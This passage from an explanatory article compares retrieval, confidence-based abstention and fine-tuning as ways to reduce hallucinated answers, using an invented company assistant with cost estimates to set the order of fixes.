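Retrieval has the best evidence. HalluHard tested leading models of the time on long answers and found that retrieval brought large gains in two of its four subjects. The case for abstention rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If a measure ranks right answers above wrong ones, withholding the lowest-ranked answers will reduce the error rate, but the model will answer fewer questions. A team can estimate both effects from a few hundred graded answers of its own. Fine-tuning has produced large improvements in research, but few companies can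 assume that a result from a small model on trivia will carry over to questions about their contracts.

For the invented assistant, the company can set a strict confidence cut-off on the day of the failed audit to limit the harm while engineers repair the search. The search repair comes next because the search caused more than half of the errors, and training cannot help a model use a passage it never received. Better passages will change the confidence scores, so the team will then have to choose the cut-off again.

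Fine-tuning makes sense only if the model still misreads passages after that. The eight misreadings in 400 answers amount to about 400 a month, which cost $64,000 at $160 each with review. Training that halved them would save $32,000 a month, minus the cost of any new errors. A newer model might achieve the same without training. The company may also have to repeat the training when it switches to a newer model, because fine-tuning applies only to the version that received it.
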